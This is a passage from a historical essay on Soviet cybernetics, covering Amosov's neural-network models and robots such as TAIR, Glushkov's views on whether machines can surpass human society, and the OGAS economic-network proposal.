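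In the shepherd example, he is brave if the link from sheep to guarding is above 0.8 and runs if it is below, but nobody has measured that link in a real shepherd. A network with hundreds of such numbers could imitate many kinds of behaviour, including some that no person has ever shown. If the modeller adjusts the numbers until the result looks human, the resemblance is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

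Amosov defended his heuristic models on the grounds that the alternative was to wait for quantitative data, which he expected to take decades. Most of the facts and theories in physiology and psychology were qualitative, and many contradicted one another. He complained that biologists ran their experiments too loosely to yield the numbers he needed. In the meantime, he argued, a heuristic model could serve as "a modern form of hypothesis". Building one forced specialists to state their assumptions precisely, and comparing it with the real system would show experimenters what to measure next.

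This is a good defence of modelling the circulation, because a surgeon can measure pressure and blood flow and correct the model if it gets them wrong. It is weaker for the mind, where it isn't clear what instrument would measure the link between two concepts, such as a sheep and a sense of duty. Amosov advised caution about the results while the properties of the elements were approximate and the structure reflected the modeller's subjective approach. He also thought that a model of several thousand elements would take so long to run that its results would lose their value, because a digital computer has to calculate simultaneous events one after another.

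A better test would put the network in a situation that its designers had not arranged to suit it.

### A cart in the park

The department got such a test when it started building robots, although Amosov had strongly objected to what he saw as a digression into hardware. Ernst Kussul, a researcher in the department, started and supervised the work. According to the department's history, colleagues "successfully reassured" Amosov. Its compilers connect the change of direction with the need for practical results, but they don't record how he was reassured or his reasons for objecting. He may have been thinking of the difficulties he had listed in 1968, when he warned that electronic elements have physical quirks unrelated to what they are meant to represent.

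The first robot, TAIR, dates from 1972 to 1975 and was, according to the history, the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. It was a powered three-wheeled cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. A cart was a sensible choice because it had no fingers, which had made Glushkov's robot arm so difficult. The network that steered it was built in hardware, with a special transistor circuit for each node and resistors for the links between nodes.

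The group tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's heart clinic. The operators gave it the coordinates of a point, which it had to reach without hitting people, trees or benches. The department was then based at the clinic, although Glushkov claimed that his institute had put up a building for Amosov's laboratory on the institute's own grounds. Either the building came later or it housed only part of the work.

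TAIR moved towards its targets and avoided obstacles. The group concluded that a fully autonomous robot controlled by a hardware network was possible in principle. "In principle" seems about right, because the history does not record the number of runs or collisions. The tests also showed that organising a robot's interaction with a natural environment was complicated, and that the network would need to be trainable.

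Amosov's theory had always included learning, but an ordinary resistor keeps the same value however often current passes through it. If TAIR's links were ordinary resistors, as the description suggests, its designers had to decide in advance how strongly each signal should affect each node, and the cart could not learn from hitting a bench. The simulations had the same problem, but a wrong guess in the park could cause a collision, while on a computer the modeller could simply adjust the numbers.

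Even so, the park tested only a small part of the theory, because steering around pedestrians doesn't require a conscience or any idea of what they feel.

The group presented the work and showed a short film of the robot at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi in 1975. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975) described the network's structure and inputs and set out a programme for refining it. Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina, who had earlier simulated the mind, wrote a companion paper, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independant Control* (1975).

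The next robot was MALYSH ("little one"), in 1979, which the group used to study how to teach a robot with a neural network. STAR, of 1980 and 1981, was a prototype for testing the control of a larger transport robot based on a commercial loader. Gol'tsev and Kussul' (1982) worked on the theory of steering among obstacles in *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*.

The Ministry of Defence commissioned MAVR (1984–1986), a robot meant to cross rough ground by itself. Its barrel-shaped wheels housed and protected the control circuits. Rangefinders, optical sensors and touch sensors fed an onboard network, which selected the direction of movement or another action.

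By then robots were a Soviet priority, and the party and government had issued direct instructions about them. This gave many artificial intelligence researchers a place to work. But Soviet industry could not use intelligent devices effectively, and the robotics boom faded. MAVR was the department's last robot of this period.

### The department after Amosov

Kussul took over the department when Amosov stepped down, in 1990 according to the museum guide. The department had already begun to use neural networks for other purposes. The group summed up its work of the 1980s in a collective book, *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots*. Much of the book dealt with subjects other than robots, including expert systems, which are programs that give advice based on a specialist's knowledge. Specialists often find this knowledge hard to put into words, particularly when it consists of rough judgements.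 The department's program VESTA helped them set it out themselves as a neural network, then automatically converted the network into a decision-support system.

VESTA was a modest answer to Amosov's old difficulty. The links still depended on somebody's judgement, but that judgement now came from a person who knew the subject, and the program only had to reproduce what that person thought, rather than be a correct theory of the mind.

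The department shrank in the 1990s. According to the museum guide, some of the staff left for Moscow and most moved to other institutes in Kyiv, leaving only the artificial intelligence group. Amosov stayed friends with its members for the rest of his life. In 1997 he and his team received a second State Prize for biocybernetics. Kasatkina, who had worked on the 1973 simulations, was still writing about his ideas in 2013, as a co-author of *The implementation of the ideas of Academician N. M. Amosov in neural information technologies*.

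## What each man expected of machines that outthink people

In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists, including mathematicians, philosophers, engineers and biologists, met in Moscow to discuss the philosophical problems of cybernetics. Glushkov was a prominent participant. Six of the ten reports dealt closely with artificial intelligence. According to the CIA's 1964 survey, the liveliest argument was over whether a machine can think.

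The participants divided the subject into three questions. They largely agreed that models could reproduce complex human intellectual activity, since machines already imitated some of it. They disagreed about whether a machine could surpass people, particularly in creative tasks such as finding new problems, and argued most sharply about whether a machine could be conscious.

Pyotr Anokhin, a leading neurophysiologist, thought machines could not surpass people. In his view, a machine solves only the problems people set, using algorithms people put into it. Glushkov and A. A. Feldbaum, an electronics specialist, replied that some machines working on a complicated problem already set themselves a series of smaller ones and solved them.

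This answers only half of Anokhin's objection. A program for proving a theorem may first prove a simpler statement that no person chose. But that statement is useful only because somebody wanted the theorem proved, so Anokhin could have accepted the example and still said that the original problem came from a person.

### Smarter than a group, but not than society

Glushkov also told the conference that artificial systems could reproduce any form of human thought, which follows from his argument about algorithmic universality if one accepts it. But he agreed that while a machine could be "smarter" than one person or even a group, it could not be smarter than human society as a whole. According to the CIA's summary, which may not use his exact words, his reason was that "it was precisely man who created machines for his use" and not the reverse, so the destiny of man would always matter more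 in thought and cognition.

The limit doesn't follow from this reason, because a machine's purpose doesn't determine how much it can do, though it may determine who should decide how to use it. People built telescopes for their own use, for example, but all of humanity together could not see the moons of Neptune without one.

The foreword to *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol’man and Pekelis, 1968), an anthology of Soviet and foreign essays, takes the same reasoning further. It argues that machines do intellectual work only because people designed them for a purpose, and that this would remain true even if machines wrote their own programs, refused badly stated problems, or built improved versions of themselves. That may be true, but the tenth generation of such machines could still be more intelligent than anyone alive.

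Kolmogorov, who had also attended the 1962 conference, was more careful in his essay for the same anthology. He asked whether machines could reproduce and evolve, whether they could feel glad or sad or want something, and whether they could set themselves problems that their designers had not given them. He thought it was "hardly intelligent" to avoid such questions, as people sometimes did, by defining a machine as merely something man-made. He was equally impatient with the argument that people must be superior because every sufficiently rich formal system leaves some questions unanswered. This argument assumes that people can answer any question and calculate forever, though he joked that humanity would have to settle the worlds of other stars to get through the calculations. By that standard, people can't think either.

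Glushkov's limit is easier to defend if "society as a whole" includes its machines. A society that owns a brilliant machine can use both the machine's answers and everything its people know, so it should do at least as well as the machine alone. But this assumes that people can recognise a good answer and remain free to act on it. The limit would also hold in a society where the machine did nearly all the thinking, so it gives people little reassurance about their own role.

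Another possible defence is that intelligence is social. Berg and colleagues wrote that it makes no sense to speak of intelligence outside society, because thought and consciousness arise from people interacting as they work. On this view, a machine would have learned everything it knew from society. But pupils sometimes surpass their teachers, and a machine that worked with people all day would hardly be outside society.

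Glushkov probably didn't think that lacking an inner life would limit machines. The CIA placed him on the same side of the debate about consciousness as Kolmogorov, who held that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would be a thinking being. Their opponents said that consciousness had a subjective element that came from labour and social relations during human evolution.

He may have accepted the limit partly to reassure these opponents. A Party committee co-sponsored the conference, and a claim that machines might outthink the whole of socialist society would have been provocative. However, the CIA concluded that Marxist doctrine was not holding back research in this area, and called the debates a rare example of intellectual freedom in the USSR. He could simply have believed what he said.

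His later ambitions were hard to reconcile with the limit. In his dictation of 9 January 1982, Glushkov said the "ultimate goal" of his institute's work on automating research was for computers to design experiments, set up the apparatus, process the results, check existing theories and, if necessary, create new ones. They would do this at first in dialogue with a scientist and later independently, even producing the printed paper. For the near term, he planned only to have designs ready by the end of 1983 for automating two or three kinds of laboratory, such as those that study crystals with X-rays.

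Science is one of the best examples of something that society does better than any person or small group. If computers did all of it, people would still have to decide what they wanted science for. This may be what Glushkov meant by man's destiny mattering more. If so, his limit was about who should be in charge, and he was wrong to express it as a limit on how clever a machine could become.

### Who turns the knobs

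Glushkov had faced a practical version of this question at a steelworks in Dniprodzerzhynsk. Around 1960, his staff connected the "Kyiv" computer by telegraph to sensors on a Bessemer converter, which blasts air through molten iron to burn out the carbon. Melting the steel took 12 to 14 minutes. If the operator stopped too late, the steel had too little carbon and was fit only for things like beds, so operators tended to stop early, wait 30 to 40 minutes for a laboratory test, and then blow again. The computer advised them how to run the process with fewer blows.

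The operator still turned the knobs because, as Glushkov explained, no director would let "an incomprehensible machine" control such expensive equipment. If the steel froze in the converter, the plant would have to blow up the converter, at a cost of tens of millions of rubles, and somebody would have to take responsibility.

Glushkov then proposed a contest to the directors of the plants in the experiment. For three days the best operators ran production without the computer, and for another three days any operator ran it with the computer's advice. The operators with the computer did better at every plant, by 10 to 12 per cent in metallurgy and 4 per cent in soda production. Three days is a short trial, and Glushkov wanted to sell the machine. But if his figures are right, ordinary operators with a computer already outperformed the best operators without one.

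Glushkov kept a person at the controls because of the directors' psychology and their fear of blame, though it was also a sensible safeguard. He says he was not thinking of replacing the person "in the beginning", which suggests he might do so once the directors trusted the machine. Official worries of the period were another reason for more automation. According to the CIA, an article in the Party journal *Kommunist* had warned that production was becoming too fast and complicated for people to control, and that machines would have to take over even some of their mental work.

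### A machine with feelings of its own

Amosov also hoped for models that would surpass human intelligence. But some Soviet researchers doubted that imitating the brain would achieve this. According to the CIA, they believed that slow evolution had left the brain with limited speed and memory, so even a perfect copy would do no better. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised engineers to copy nature "creatively rather than literally".

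This objection is strong against an exact copy of one brain, but weaker against Amosov's project. He wanted to reproduce the mind's organisation in a different material, and a network built that way could in principle have more nodes than a brain or run faster. The computers of the time were too slow for him to test this any time soon.

In Amosov's theory, an artificial mind would need something like feelings, because feelings help determine which action comes first in an M-network. It would also need a counterpart of the will, a mechanism that chooses one action and holds back the others. Amosov therefore treated Kolmogorov's question about whether a machine could want something as a design problem. American readers could read the theory in *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (1967), the English translation of his 1965 book. He developed it further in a 1969 book whose title translates as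 *Artificial Mind*.

In the debate of 1962, Anokhin said that people supply a machine's problems, and Glushkov's limit depended on people supplying its purposes. A machine with its own hunger, fear or curiosity would have another source of problems and purposes. It might come to want something other than the use people built it for.

The theory also suggests a remedy. Amosov believed that upbringing could make the actions society needs stronger than instinct, and the designers of an artificial mind could try to raise it the same way. But upbringing doesn't always work, and the designers would need a way to check whether it had. If the machine learned for itself, its links might be almost as hard to interpret as a person's. These consequences follow from the theory, whether or not Amosov drew them himself.

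### Computers to help run society

Both men wanted to use computers to manage society as well as to imitate thought. Glushkov's main proposal was OGAS, a nationwide automated system for managing the Soviet economy. According to Kitov, Keldysh arranged for Glushkov to meet Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy head of the Soviet government, in 1962. Kosygin liked the idea, and a commission under Glushkov completed a preliminary design in 1964.

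The design called for more than a hundred computing centres in Soviet cities, linked to each other and to about 20,000 centres at factories and other organisations. The network would have a distributed data bank and a set of mathematical models of the economy. That autumn the heads of the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, received the design badly. Glushkov recalled that he sent the project to the government and that "there were no decisions on it". He kept working on the idea, and in a 1975 book he described a system that would gather reports from the whole economy and compare paths of development before the planners chose one.

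Glushkov claimed that his institute was the first in the world to propose a computer network. It was probably not the first even in the Soviet Union. Anatoly Kitov's son writes that his father, an engineer, had been proposing a national network of computing centres since 1958, and in 1959 sent Khrushchev a plan for one to serve both the economy and the armed forces. The son has an interest in the matter, but he cites publications from 1958 and 1961 and is otherwise full of praise for Glushkov.

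Glushkov also described what such a system would do for ordinary people in a 1980 magazine essay about a city of the future. DataArt, a technology company, reproduces part of it in its online exhibition *Victor Glushkov*. Citizens would buy cars, furniture and country houses only by bank transfer. Swindlers would have little to gain, because cash would buy only things like radishes and ice cream. People would book theatre and train tickets through one service and stop wasting their free time on errands. He was right about the convenience, but whoever ran the system would also have a record of every important purchase, which would give them considerable power in a one-party state.

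Glushkov tried to apply similar methods to his own institute, where his deputies had spent six months failing to agree on how to divide the rooms. He devised a procedure that calculated each group's share from its staff, equipment and priority, so that a deputy would only have to sign the result. Every week a computer would pick room numbers at random, and inspectors would try the doors. Groups that left their rooms empty would get less space next time.

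A procedure like this works best when everyone agrees on what to measure. Amosov's interest in personality is relevant to the harder problem of what people want. His 1968 booklet covers complex systems from the cell to society and proposes using computer models to improve management in medicine, psychology and economics. His warning about changing desires applies to Glushkov's system, OGAS, which could have recorded a shortage of shoes much faster than clerks but would have had more trouble predicting that people would stop wanting that kind of shoe.

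In principle, a model of society whose nodes were people with changing feelings could have supplied what OGAS lacked. But it would have had all the difficulties of Amosov's model of one mind, multiplied by the number of people. The centenary article *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* credits him with innovative methods for studying the foundations of society and personality, but it is a tribute in a neurosurgery journal and does not establish that his methods could predict what a society would do.

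According to the same tribute, Amosov also wrote many popular books about health and carried out an "experiment in rejuvenation" on himself. The experiment was an attempt to stay young, which is a different aim from preserving a person after death.

### The list of January 1982

Glushkov did not mention Amosov, Kussul or TAIR in his account of his institute's artificial intelligence research, though he included even Parkhomenko, whose robot arm had failed. The account is the best evidence of whether he regarded Amosov's work as part of his own programme, and these omissions suggest he did not.

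Earlier the same day, Glushkov had talked about the department's transfer to his institute and about the heart-lung machine and valves. So he remembered Amosov as a surgeon whom the institute had equipped, but did not mention him when he turned to thinking machines.

The omission is most striking where the subjects overlap. Glushkov said that his abandoned work with Stogniy belonged to what people now called semantic networks, but he did not mention that Amosov's group was using such networks in robots. He also complained about the lack of a robot arm without mentioning that one of his own departments had sent a self-driving cart through a park.

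There are innocent explanations for this. Glushkov's network connected words, while Amosov's connected concepts and feelings, so he may not have seen them as similar. He used "robots" to mean machines with a hand and vision, and TAIR had neither. He may also have classed the department under biology, since the institute had a separate sector for biological cybernetics. During the TAIR project the department was based at Amosov's clinic, so Glushkov would not have come across the cart during an ordinary day at the institute.

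Together these explanations are more plausible than a deliberate snub. But Glushkov can't have thought biology irrelevant to machines, because from 1977 he chaired a scientific council on bionics, the branch of engineering that borrows ideas from living things. He probably knew about Amosov's network and did not consider it important to his own plans.

Amosov took part in the institute's scientific life. DataArt credits Glushkov with establishing the journal *Kibernetika*, now *Cybernetics and Systems Analysis*, in 1965. The journal published Amosov's article on simulating thought in 1968 and his "Algorithm of intellect and its evolution" in 1979. The second article has four references, all to work by Amosov or his group. A short reference list is weak evidence by itself, but Glushkov had by then spent twenty years on algorithms and reasoning machines, and Amosov would probably have cited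 him if he had seen their two programmes as one.
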